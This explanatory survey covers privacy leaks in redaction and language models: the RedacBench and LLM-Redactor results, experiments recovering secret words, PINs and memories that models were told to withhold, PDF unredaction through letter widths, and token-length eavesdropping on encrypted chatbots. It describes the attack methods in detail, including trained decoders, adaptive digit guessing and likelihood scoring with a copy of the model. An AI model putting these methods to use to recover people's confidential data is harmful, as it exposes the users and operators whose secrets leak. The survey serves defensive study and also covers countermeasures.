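The similarly named *RedacBench* measures inference. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) collected 514 texts: 342 Enron emails, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and 36 student essays. They wrote 187 security policies, ranging from a rule that instructors' names are confidential to one that covers all strategic business information. The redaction tool receives each text with the policies that apply to it.

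The researchers also listed 8,053 propositions, the smallest separate facts that a reader can infer from the texts. A language model drafted the list and two annotators corrected it. The propositions for one email, which asks for help financing a building project, include that the project is a 134-unit apartment complex and that the land purchase should close in mid-January. Some propositions are only implied. If a writer mentions attending a meeting at a company, the list may say that the writer is affiliated with that company.

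A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the redacted text and marks each proposition true or false. It must mark a proposition true if the text states or necessarily implies it, and it may not use outside knowledge. The security score is the share of policy-violating propositions that the judge can no longer infer, and the utility score is the share of the other propositions that it can still infer.

Eleven language models redacted text using two methods. In masking, the model removes words and phrases that violate the policy. In adversarial rewriting, the model lists everything in the text that violates the policy, with reasons, then rewrites the text in more general terms, for example by replacing a name with "the employee". A second round applies the same steps to the result.

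| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 35.9–51.6% | 72.8–85.1% |
| One round of rewriting | 46.5–72.3% | 48.7–75.2% |
| Two rounds of rewriting | 57.4–80.9% | 37.6–64.8% |
| Redaction by hand (three versions) | 62.8–72.6% | 57.5–85.2% |

With every model, masking left about half or more of the sensitive facts in place. GPT-5-mini got the highest security score, 80.9%, after two rounds of rewriting, but the rewriting also removed nearly two thirds of the facts it should have kept.

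One of the Enron emails in the benchmark recommends an employee, Patti Sullivan, for an award because she covered for a colleague on leave. Masking with GPT-4.1-mini removed her name but kept the fact that she had worked seven days a week for about two months, which her colleagues would recognise. After three rounds of rewriting, the email praised "the team member" for taking on extra responsibilities during a colleague's absence. Over the whole benchmark, three rounds with GPT-4.1-mini removed 75% of sensitive facts and kept 47% of the others. Rewriting can also introduce errors. In GPT-4.1's rewrites, 3.4% of the facts had no support in the original.

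The researchers' own hand redactions show that redaction can remove sensitive facts without losing so many others. Their first version removed 62.8% of sensitive facts, more than any model's masking, and kept 85.2% of the rest. But the researchers had built the benchmark and knew what kind of facts it would score.

Redaction tools do worse when they process a text in pieces. When GPT-4.1-nano redacted each text a sentence or short paragraph at a time, as it might in a live conversation, its security score fell from 64.1% to 55.2%. It had to redact each piece without the later passages that could make a detail in it sensitive.

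### How much depends on the judge

Jeon and colleagues found that their judge wrongly rejected 1.5% of the propositions when it read the original texts, and wrongly accepted 2.6% after they had removed the supporting evidence. Despite these low error rates, the security score varied widely when different models judged the same texts, which GPT-4.1 had masked. The score was 36.4% with the usual judge, 31.8% with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, and 86.6% with GPT-5.

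GPT-5 also found only 36.8% of the harmless facts in the masked texts, compared with 82.0% for the usual judge. It apparently applied "necessarily implies" more strictly and rejected most propositions of both kinds. All five judges ranked the methods in the same order, with two rounds of rewriting ahead of one round, and masking last. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that rewriting removes more than masking, but it can't establish what percentage of secrets either method removes.

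A real attacker can act on a probable guess, look things up, and combine texts, so these judges may miss facts that an attacker would recover. But a judge only has to confirm propositions it is given, which is easier than thinking of them as an attacker must. Some judges may also have memorized the Enron and Clinton emails during training, a problem that affects attack experiments too.

Another approach is to have a model try to recover the hidden values. In the trial reported in *SurrogateShield*, a Claude model recovered 1.53% of the values behind ordinary placeholders. This avoids using a judge that has been given the answer, but it tests only whether the attacker can restore what the tool hid. In the pharmacist's note, the attacker would have to guess "9 June" and would get no credit for working out who was in treatment.

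### Roles and relationships

The weakest judge appears in a study with one of the most striking results. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, compared eight ways to protect a prompt on its way to a cloud model:

- answering it with a small model on the user's own machine
- replacing sensitive spans with numbered tags
- rephrasing it with a local model
- running the cloud model inside secure hardware that its operator can't read
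- running the model's first layers locally and sending only the intermediate results
- computing on encrypted data
- splitting the data among several servers that don't cooperate
- replacing random words, in the manner of differential privacy

One benchmark only simulated the model-splitting, encryption and multi-server methods, whose leak rates of zero follow from the design. It tested the other methods on 1,300 synthetic prompts generated from 64 templates.

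On prose full of names and numbers, tags alone exposed all or part of 15.3% of the sensitive items. Combining tags with rephrasing and local answering cut this to 0.6%. Most of that improvement came from the local model, which answered 94% of these prompts without sending them off the machine.

The hardest prompts identified people through roles and relationships, as in "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor". On these prompts, the same combination still exposed 43.6% of items. The local model had handled 54% of the prompts, so by this measure nearly everything sent to the cloud leaked. But the measure is crude because it counts any four-character match, and descriptions of two different executives will share some words.

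In a semantic test, Agyemang and colleagues used a judge model to classify whether the outgoing text still identified the same person or organisation. It did in 95% of the unredacted prompts, 95% of the masked ones and 100% of the rephrased ones, according to the model's classifications. The researchers conclude that a description of someone's role and relationships survives both masking and rephrasing, and that removing it would make the prompt useless.

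The test used only 20 prompts and a small judge, Llama 3.2 3B. With so few prompts, a result of 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 75% to nearly 100%. The judge also had the identity of the person each prompt described, and the researchers report no check with texts about other people, so a judge that always answered yes would have produced almost the same figures. A stranger probably could not identify anyone from "a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor" once the company's name is removed, although a colleague might.

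Wen and Li's interview experiment, where attackers had to come up with the right name themselves, gives the general point better support. Masking more names did little to stop them, but removing the phrases that had led to identification worked much better and changed very little of the text. The limit is therefore less absolute than Agyemang and colleagues suggest.

The researchers' advice to practitioners shows the risk of using a detection score in place of an inference score. They recommend combining local answering, tags and rephrasing, which had a leak rate of at most 0.5% for identity carried by roles and relationships. But that figure counts only exact copies of the marked phrases, and rephrasing protected nobody in the researchers' own semantic test.

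## Experiments on secrets that a model is told to withhold

Operators often put confidential material in a model's context window and tell the model not to reveal it. For example, a shop's chatbot might have a staff discount code in its instructions, and a personal assistant might have its user's PIN in a memory file. If the model obeys, its answers contain only text about something else, with no placeholder or gap. Experiments published in 2026 found that an observer can sometimes work out the secret from those answers.

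The leak is possible because a language model calculates the probability of each next word from everything in its context window, including material irrelevant to the request. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* and measured it in 13 leading models. *Guilt by Association* (2026) used prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" and found that Henry's liking for koalas still influenced the answer about Michael, so the effect isn't just the model drawing conclusions about a person from what it knows about them. The later experiments add an instruction to keep the irrelevant material secret.

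### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the word. But when the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a woman who finds an old stringed instrument and draws a bow across it. When it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens.

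The model that wrote the stories then acted as the guesser. In one test, it had up to 20 tries to name the word. In another, it read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word, so random guessing would be right half the time. The researchers also repeated the second test with a stricter instruction telling the writer to avoid any theme or image associated with the word.

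| Model | Right story picked, told not to mention or hint | Right story picked, told to avoid all associations | Words named outright, told not to mention or hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 of 30 |
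| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 of 30 |

A score far below 50% also indicates a leak. Under the stricter instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the wrong story three times out of four, because a story written to avoid a word resembles that word less than an unrelated story does. When the secret was "patience", for example, it wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at over 90 miles an hour. An observer who knew about the instruction could reverse every answer and be right 75% of the time. Reversing GPT-5.4's answers gives 58% accuracy under the milder instruction and 91% under the stricter one, so the stricter wording made its stories much easier to match to their secrets.

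The stricter instruction helped against an observer with no candidate word in mind. Across seven models, the number of words named outright fell from 45 to 2 of 210. Telling the guesser to look for topics the writer seemed to avoid didn't help it much in picking between stories. Of the six models tested this way, only Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 rose above 50%.

This kind of leakage depends on the model having choices to make. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models kept telling the same ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Only Llama 4 clearly leaked the secret word in five-paragraph essays. Leakage also depended on which secret words were chosen. When they were nouns picked at random from a frequency list, such as "panel" and "banker", the four models that leaked most scored between 60% and 70%.

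An observer can detect the leak with a different model from the one that wrote the story. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right DeepSeek story 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did. Small models seemed safer, as Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models are better at keeping track of their instructions and write more varied text, which gives the secret more decisions to influence.

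The researchers also tried decoys. They told the writer to keep its secret but focus on a different word, such as "copper" in place of "violin". With Llama 4, detection of the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy became detectable at 71%. With DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.6, detection of the real secret fell by 16 to 19 percentage points, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the decoy failed. In 75 trials of open guessing, the guesser named the real word 12 times and the decoy 9 times, and never named both for the same story. A decoy therefore seems to replace the secret's influence with its own, at least for single words in short stories.

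### A number that reveals itself by its absence

In one of the story experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to avoid all associations with its secret. It usually wrote about lighthouse keepers, whether the secret was "violin", "copper" or "entropy", but when the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Anyone who had seen the other stories could have guessed the secret from the absence of a lighthouse.

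Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, call this kind of avoidance suppression. Suppose a model's secret is 47, and someone repeatedly asks it for 20 random numbers between 00 and 99. Suppose also that the model never prints 47 and chooses evenly among the rest. After ten lists, about 13 other numbers will also be missing by chance, leaving an observer with about 14 candidates. After 50 lists, there is a better than 99% chance that 47 is the only number missing.

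Real models are harder to read, because they favour some numbers over others whatever the secret is. An observer has to know what a particular model's lists normally look like before an absence means anything. Most models also print the secret occasionally. Fairoze and colleagues therefore measure suppression on a scale:

suppression = 1 − (how often the model prints the secret ÷ how often it would by chance)

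A model that never prints the secret scores 1, and a model that treats the secret like any other number scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.69.

### Guessing digits from eight commercial models

Fairoze and colleagues set up the attack as a guessing game. A model has a secret in its context window and an instruction to protect it. The attacker sends harmless requests, reads the answers and tries to guess the secret. The attacker can see the text but not the model's output probabilities, and can practise beforehand on the same public model with secrets they choose.

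In the main test, the secret was a random number of one, two, four or eight digits. When the researchers asked for it directly, the eight models refused in all 160 attempts. The researchers also made harmless requests, such as for lists of random numbers, tables of invented data, recipes and sports results. For each model and each secret length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten answers to each request. They trained a decoder on most of these answers and tested it on the rest. The decoder is a small language model that predicts the digits of the secret from an answer.

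With one-digit secrets, the decoders were right every time for six of the eight models. With two digits, they recovered every secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and got 94.5% to 99.5% of the digits right for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4. With four digits, they recovered the whole secret 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% of the time from Gemini 3.1 Pro. With eight digits, the best result was 41% of individual digits recovered from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% for random guessing. The first digit was the easiest to recover, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro the best attack always got the first of eight digits right.

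The 82% came from an adaptive attack, which involves guessing the first digit, asking for more random numbers that begin with it, guessing the next digit, and so on. Without this adaptation, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 44%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the adaptive version did worse than the plain one, at 23%.

Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked little if anything about two-digit secrets, and no attack recovered longer secrets from them at better than chance. The decoder did recover one-digit secrets, 99% of the time from Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% of the time from GPT-5.4 nano.

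These results are best cases, because the researchers report the request and decoder that worked best for each model and secret length. The two-digit decoders were also trained on every possible secret. A real attacker could do the same, since there are only 100 two-digit numbers, but covering every secret becomes harder as secrets get longer. At four digits, nearly all the test secrets were absent from the decoder's training data. The signal does come from the secret, because the decoders stopped working when the researchers retrained them on answers matched to the wrong secrets.

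Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression. Their best evidence is a test with several numbers in the context window, only one of them protected. With a two-digit secret, the decoder recovered the protected number from Gemini 3.1 Pro 54% of the time, from GPT-5.4 49% and from Claude Opus 4.6 38%. It recovered the unprotected numbers about 1% of the time, as expected by chance, so being in the context was not enough to make a number leak.

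The comparison between models is weaker evidence. Models that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but this mainly reflects the gap between leaky and resistant models. Among the three leakiest models, the correlation was no better than chance, and Claude Opus 4.6 leaked more than GPT-5.4 despite suppressing less.

### Why repeated answers add up

In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who has a copy of the model, which is possible when a company builds its service on a freely downloadable one. This attacker needs no decoder, because they can use the copy to calculate how likely each answer would be under each possible secret.

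The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a four-digit PIN as a password and told it not to reveal the password. Then they asked for ten random even numbers between 0 and 9999. To test a candidate PIN s, the attacker puts it into the same instructions, written c(s), and computes how well the model would have predicted the list y that it actually produced:

ℓ(y; s) = (1/T) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | c(s), y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

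Here yₜ is the t-th token of the list and T is the number of tokens. Dividing by T gives long and short lists the same weight. The attacker adds up the scores for all the lists and chooses the PIN with the highest total. This closely follows the leakage formula in the opening section, where the best guess is the secret that makes the observed output most probable if all secrets are equally likely beforehand.

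Using a single list, the attack identified the correct option among four possible PINs and no password 77% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers then discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. Accuracy stayed above 73%, so the attack did not depend on copies or near copies of the PIN.

Finding one PIN among all 10,000 took more lists. With about 20 lists per PIN, all passed through the same strict filter, the attack recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly. The right PIN was among the top five guesses for 36 of them. In an earlier trial with 12 PINs, it recovered none from one or three lists and half from 20. (The trial was too small to show a smooth trend: five lists did better than ten, and 30 did slightly worse than 20.)

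The scores add up because the probabilities of independent answers multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each list is on average twice as likely under the true PIN as under any given rival. One list reveals little when there are 9,999 rivals. After ten lists, the true PIN is 1,024 times as likely as each rival but still has only a 9% chance of being right. After twenty, the factor is about a million and the chance is 99%. In practice, some rivals will affect the lists in much the same way as the true PIN, so extra lists do less to rule them out.

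A redactor that misses a name one time in fifty also becomes less safe with repeated use, but an observer there needs a single output that contains the name. In these experiments no output contains the secret, so checking answers one at a time wouldn't reveal the leak. The abstract of *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports that leakage also grows with the number of queries in attacks on models that process both images and text. Those attacks recovered hidden context up to 80% of the time using a weaker stand-in for the target model.

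Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the attack was much less accurate when a different small model scored Qwen's lists than when Qwen scored them itself. The attack was also weaker against other models, even when it used copies of those models. In trials with six PINs each, it recovered one from Phi-3.5-Mini and none from OLMo-2-7B.

### Whether firmer instructions help

An operator might respond to these leaks by writing a stricter instruction. Fairoze and colleagues tested five wordings of the instruction with two-digit secrets. The table shows the share of digits that the decoder got right with four of those wordings. Random guessing would get 10% right.

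| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One line: keep it private | Entry in a memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 23% | 24% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the longest and most forceful instruction produced the most leakage. This fits the idea that suppression causes the leakage, since the more strongly a model avoids a number, the more noticeable the number's absence is.

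The low figures on the right may understate the leakage, because the researchers trained each decoder only on answers given under the standard instruction, and it could have missed a different pattern under casual wording. The test also covered only ten secrets per model. The rise under the formal policy is more convincing, because the decoders did better even though they hadn't trained on that wording either.

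Bhardwaj and colleagues found the opposite on Qwen3-8B. With the ordinary instruction, their five-way test was right 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Its accuracy fell to 60% when they told the model not to let the password affect the numbers, to 50% when they told it to act as if there were no password, and to 44% when they warned it of an audit for leaks.

The experiments used different instructions as well as different models. The formal policy used by Fairoze and colleagues forbids printing, paraphrasing or encoding the secret, and a model can comply by avoiding the number. Two of the instructions that worked better on Qwen require numbers that don't depend on the password, so avoiding it would break the rule. This difference in wording may explain the different results, but nobody has tried both kinds on the same models. An operator could reasonably prefer the second kind,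 though the 44% figure shows that even the most effective wording left a good part of the signal in place.

### Memories of a user

Digits are convenient for experiments, but most of what an assistant knows about its user is in sentences. Fairoze and colleagues tested whether such sentences leak, using invented memories of the kind that AI companies store to personalise answers. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 15 randomly selected memories about one user, had it carry out routine writing tasks, and trained a detector to tell from the model's writing whether a given memory had been in the context window. This is membership inference, in which the attacker already has a candidate memory and wants to find out whether it was there.

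In one example, the model wrote an email to a performance review committee. The email mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, so anyone could tell that the memory about court was present. Another memory recorded that the user had read two books on adoption. The email didn't mention adoption, but the detector still identified that memory.

The researchers report each detector's advantage, the share of present memories it flags minus the share of absent ones it flags. Their detector's advantage was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a general-purpose model that read the text and looked for signs of the memory.

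The gap is partly because the trained detector flags memories more readily. It flagged 64% of the memories that were present and 32% of those that weren't, so many of its alarms were false. The text reader flagged only 8% and 2%. At the same 2% false-alarm rate, the trained detector found 14% of the memories that were present. That is an improvement over the text reader's 8%, but it would rarely let an attacker be confident about a particular user. The test covered only one user profile and one model.

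### What the attacker has to know

The digit attacks require the attacker to know which model the target uses and how many digits the secret has. Fairoze and colleagues found that a decoder trained on one leaky model worked partly on others, so uncertainty about the model is an obstacle but perhaps not a decisive one. Training a decoder on two-digit secrets cost about $7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $523 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the adaptive attack on four-digit secrets cost about $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. A finished decoder works against every user of the model it was trained on, so the cost per victim could be low.

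All the secrets were random. PINs that people choose, such as birthdays, could be easier to guess because an attacker can start with likely candidates, but the decoders have not been tested on them. Neither digit study tested an access key. A four-digit PIN holds about 13 bits of uncertainty, while a key of 40 random letters and digits holds about 238. Recovery dropped sharply between four and eight digits, which suggests that a whole key would be far harder to recover.

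Clutter in the context window also affects leakage, and real assistants usually have cluttered contexts. When the two-digit secret was one entry in a memory file full of other numbers, the decoder's success rate fell to 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1% for GPT-5.4, though it stayed at 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets in the same setting, the decoder recovered 0.3% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.2% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both figures are well above the 0.01% expected by chance but far below the 82% in the headline result.

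Leakage also depends heavily on the kind of request. Requests for lists of numbers as long as the secret leaked by far the most, while open-ended writing and short conversations leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no leak when they asked for numbers between 1 and 10, because the lists were nearly identical whatever the PIN. An assistant that never has a reason to produce random numbers is therefore less exposed to these attacks.

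Deleting the digits from a model's answers isn't entirely safe, however. In a further test, Fairoze and colleagues gave six models a one-digit secret and 178 requests from real chatbot users, deleted every digit from the answers, and tried to recover the secret from the remaining text. A decoder that compared the meaning of sentences was right 61% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, and one that used only the length of the answer was right 41% of the time for GPT-5.4, compared with 10% by chance. A single digit is a very small secret, but the result means that suppressed numbers can't be the only channel for the leak.

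These leaks are all accidental, and deliberate attacks are a different problem. Fairoze and colleagues also showed that an attacker who can plant instructions in what a personal assistant reads can sometimes extract a full Social Security number.

### Noise, even output and separation

Bhardwaj and colleagues added random noise to the scores Qwen3-8B uses to pick its next token, but only for the 22 tokens that make up numbers. The attack recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with moderate noise, and none with strong noise. Moderate noise made the model about 6% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, and strong noise made it 24% worse. Adding noise to the scores of all tokens did far more damage.

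The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the noise worked, because the runs with noise also used a less precise version of the model. The main experiment used that version without noise and recovered 48% of PINs. If these six PINs were as easy to recover as those in the main experiment, there would be about a 2% chance of recovering none of them without noise, and about a 13% chance of recovering at most one. Strong noise therefore probably helped, but the result for moderate noise could be due to chance.

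Fairoze and colleagues propose training a model to print the secret exactly as often as any other number, so that an observer can't identify it by its frequency. If the secret were 47, an output filter that deleted every 47 would undo this protection, because the number's absence would reveal it. The proposal is untested, and it works only when the possible secrets form a short list. It would not protect a user's medical history, because the possible sentences are too many to list.

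The more dependable remedy is to keep the secret out of the context window, which Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend for credentials and sensitive records. An agent that has to log in to a service does not need to read the password. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a separate program, called a broker, that holds the credentials. The agent asks the broker for permission to perform one kind of action, such as sending a certain form of request to a certain address. If the rules allow it, the agent receives a handle that works only in the current session. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the request again, adds the password, sends the request, and removes any credentials from the reply.

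Companies already keep credentials where the model can't read them. Anthropic stores its agents' login tokens in a vault, and a separate program fetches them when a tool needs them. Anthropic notes elsewhere that credentials that never enter the agent's working environment can't leak from it, whatever the cause. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault sold by their own employer, Corvic AI, and it passed all 16 checks. In one check, a program made an authenticated request to GitHub without a password appearing anywhere the program could read.

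Keeping the password in a separate vault protects it but doesn't limit what an agent can do with it. If the password allows the agent to delete files, someone who misleads the agent can still get it to delete them. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to rate the danger from overly broad permissions at 20 out of 25 without the vault and 15 with it.

A model sometimes has to read confidential material to do its job, as when a patient asks it to explain a test result. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise for such cases, based on differential privacy. The method runs the model on two versions of a document, one with the sensitive words and one without, and blends the two sets of next-word probabilities so that the result stays within a fixed distance of the probabilities from the version without them.

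One test of the new method had Qwen 2.5 7B paraphrase European court judgments. An attacker with five candidates for the hidden words picked the right ones up to 63% of the time when the model paraphrased the full text, and 26% to 29% of the time with the new method. Removing the words before paraphrasing gave about 28%, and random guessing would give 20%. The method therefore protected the words about as well as removing them did, and its paraphrases were only slightly better. The formal privacy guarantee covers only words that someone has marked as sensitive, and it is loose. The reported privacy budgets ran from 16 to 66 for a whole text, and even a budget of 16 would allow the hidden words to make an output almost nine million times as likely.

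## Measurements of length leaks in deployed products

Researchers have measured how much the size of hidden text reveals in PDF files with names blacked out and in chatbots that send their answers over an encrypted connection. The width of the gap in a PDF narrows down which names could fit. An observer of an encrypted chat can't read the messages, but their size and timing vary with the answer.

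### Letter widths in PDF files

Most documents use a proportional font, in which a W takes up more room than an i. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, list the letter widths in Microsoft Word's version of Times New Roman. The units are 1/2,048 of the type size, so in 12-point type an n, at 1,024 units, is 6 points or 2.1 mm wide. Adding up the letters gives the width of a name:

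| Name | Letter widths | Total | Width in 12-point type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | 1,366 + 909 + 683 + 569 + 909 + 683 | 5,119 | 10.6 mm |
| Calder | 1,366 + 909 + 569 + 1,024 + 909 + 683 | 5,460 | 11.3 mm |
| Cather | 1,366 + 909 + 569 + 1,024 + 909 + 683 | 5,460 | 11.3 mm |
| Bowman | 1,366 + 1,024 + 1,479 + 1,593 + 909 + 1,024 | 7,395 | 15.3 mm |

Calder, Bowman, Carter and Cather all have six letters, so a mask of six asterisks would fit any of them. If the hidden name is Calder and a black box covers its exact width, a reader can rule out Bowman at a glance and Carter by measuring carefully, but not Cather, which has exactly the same width as Calder. Digits nearly always have the same width, so the gap left by an account number reveals only how many digits it had.

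A PDF saved from Word can also contain a finer clue to a redacted name, in the positions of the letters that follow it on the line. The file specifies where each letter goes, and Word adjusts these positions in steps of 1/6,000 of an inch (in 12-point type), far too small to see. The letter widths Word uses to lay out a page differ slightly from those in the font. When Word saves a PDF, it adds up the differences from left to right along each line and shifts a letter whenever the total gets too large. A name's letters contribute to this total, so the shifts after the name may differ between Calder and Cather, and they stay in the file if someone later redacts the name. Bland and colleagues spent several months working out Word's method.

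### Eleven redaction tools

Bland and colleagues searched Google for redaction tools, as an ordinary user might, and tested the 11 they found. Two of the tools left different information depending on how the researchers used them.

| What stays in the file | Tools |
|---|---|
| The full text, under a black box | PDFescape Online, PDFzorro (normal mode) |
| The gap's width and the shifts | PDFelement, Qoppa PDF Studio, Foxit PDF Pro, Nitro PDF, Adobe Acrobat (if the user postpones saving) |
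| The gap's width, exactly or very nearly | OpenText Brava, iText pdfSweep |
| The gap's approximate width, in an image of the page | Rapid Redact, redactpdf.com, Adobe Acrobat (otherwise), PDFzorro (locked mode) |

Nine of the 11 tools removed the name, but all 11 revealed at least the approximate width of the gap. OpenText Brava also revealed the number of characters, because it replaced each one with a space.

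### From a width to a name

To turn these measurements into a name, an attacker needs a list of candidates. Bland and colleagues wrote a program called Edact-Ray that calculates the width and shifts each candidate would have produced and discards every candidate that doesn't match the file exactly. An ordinary laptop can test 80,000 candidates a second.

The researchers first measured the leak in a simulation. They put surnames into lines from *New York Times* articles, redacted the surnames, and had the attacker guess the most common one that fitted. Surname frequencies matched the voter rolls of three US states, which gives 13.1 bits of uncertainty about each surname. Without the document, an attacker who always guessed Smith would be correct about 1% of the time.

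| Font and program (10-point type) | Bits revealed, out of 13.1 | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, no shifts (as from Google Docs) | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% |
| Calibri, no shifts | 11.4 | 66% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% |

Calibri, for many years the default font in Microsoft Office, leaks more because its letters vary more in width. In Courier, whose letters are all the same width, the gap reveals only the number of letters, or 2.7 bits of information.

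The number of candidates matters as much as the font. When the attacker had to guess a first name and surname together, the success rate fell from 81% to 38%. Countries were much easier to guess because the list had only 566 official and common names. Even in Times New Roman without shifts, and with every country equally likely, the attacker guessed right 77% of the time.

### Real documents

In the simulation, the right name was always on the attacker's list. To see what happens without that guarantee, Bland and colleagues collected documents released under the US Freedom of Information Act, reports by government inspectors general, and files from a national security archive. They picked out 778 short redactions, nearly all of names, in lines where Word's shifts had survived.

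For 422 of these, no candidate fitted. Many of the documents probably gave the name in a form that the list didn't include, such as surname first. The remaining 356 are the "hundreds" of broken redactions that the paper reports, but only eight had a single answer left: three names in the freedom of information documents and five nationalities in the archive. The attack narrowed 15 billion combinations of first name and surname to a median of 494 in the freedom of information documents and 1,081 in the inspectors' reports.

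Some of these shortlists were also wrong. Bland and colleagues estimate that in about 17% of all cases the program found matches even though the true name wasn't on its list. That would be more than a third of the 356 shortlists. A laboratory test with a complete list could have revealed neither this problem nor the 422 failures.

Researchers who test real files usually don't know what text was redacted. Bland and colleagues could check a few cases through web searches. They also found court documents in which the names were still present under the black boxes, removed those names properly, and ran the attack. Whenever the correct name was on their list, it was also among the matches. In the two cases they describe in detail, the shortlists had 24 and 210 names, and the correct name was not the most common one on either.

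A shortlist of 494 names could be enough for a colleague to identify the person, though it may be of little use to a stranger. Bland and colleagues estimate that a Word document typically leaks about 13 bits for a surname, enough to pick out one person from 8,000 employees. The surrounding text can narrow the list further. In a March 2024 comment on Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Unredact Text*, a reader who signed as Maxwell Bland reported trying a language model for this step. The model worked like an automated web search for each name together with the relevant details.

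### Fixes for PDF redaction

The makers of PDFescape and PDFzorro have fixed the fault that left the full text in the file. Microsoft and Adobe acknowledged the attack but, as far as Bland and colleagues knew in 2023, had not made changes that would help much. More recently, pdf_oxide, a free programming library whose documentation cites the paper, included a fix that discards the original shifts between the remaining letters when it redacts text. But a reader can still measure the gap if the words after it keep their place on the page. Nobody appears to have published a new test of the 11 tools.

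The safest remedy is to change the original document before making the PDF. The US National Security Agency advises replacing the sensitive text in Word, for example with the letter "x", so that nothing in the PDF depends on it.

Turning each page into an image helps less. Bland and colleagues tried 235,560 names in each of ten lines from court documents. Exact measurements separated the names into 2,017 different widths on average. An image at 300 dots per inch still separated them into 252, and one at 600 dots per inch into 377. Some agencies cannot legally alter anything outside the redaction, so Bland and colleagues advise them to black out the whole line or at least several neighbouring words.

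### Token lengths in encrypted answers

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the server sends each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides what each message contains but typically adds only a fixed amount to its size.

Suppose a service adds 100 bytes to each token and sends the sentence "I have an itchy rash." An eavesdropper sees messages of 101, 105, 103, 106, 105 and 101 bytes. Subtracting 100 from each gives the lengths of the six tokens, including any space before a word. The eavesdropper could be someone on the same Wi-Fi network, an internet provider or a government agency.

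Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, examined 16 services and found that 11 of them leaked token lengths, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude. They trained one language model to translate token lengths into the opening sentence of an answer. A second model reconstructed each later sentence, using the previous reconstruction as context. They trained the models on more than half a million GPT-4 answers so the models could learn its usual phrasing.

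On 10,000 test answers, the attack got the gist of the opening right 55% of the time and reproduced it almost exactly 29% of the time. The paper's abstract presents these as figures for whole responses, but the figures for whole answers were 38% and 5%, and the attack reproduced only 0.3% of answers with every character correct. The standard for getting the gist right was low enough to count a reconstruction that said alcohol harms sleep when the original sentence said it harms the liver.

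Opening sentences are easier to reconstruct because assistants tend to start with stock phrases. The attack perfectly restored a line introducing the common symptoms of depression in young adults, but it turned a sentence about cider in Normandy into one about coral bleaching.

By a rough calculation, the attack can succeed only when the text is far more predictable than ordinary English. In Bland and colleagues' simulation, knowing how many letters an English word had gave about 3 bits of information. By Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, a five-letter word and its space carry about 6 bits in context, so at least 3 bits per word remain unknown after the length is known. For a 15-word sentence, that comes to 45 bits, or about 35 trillion possible sentences.

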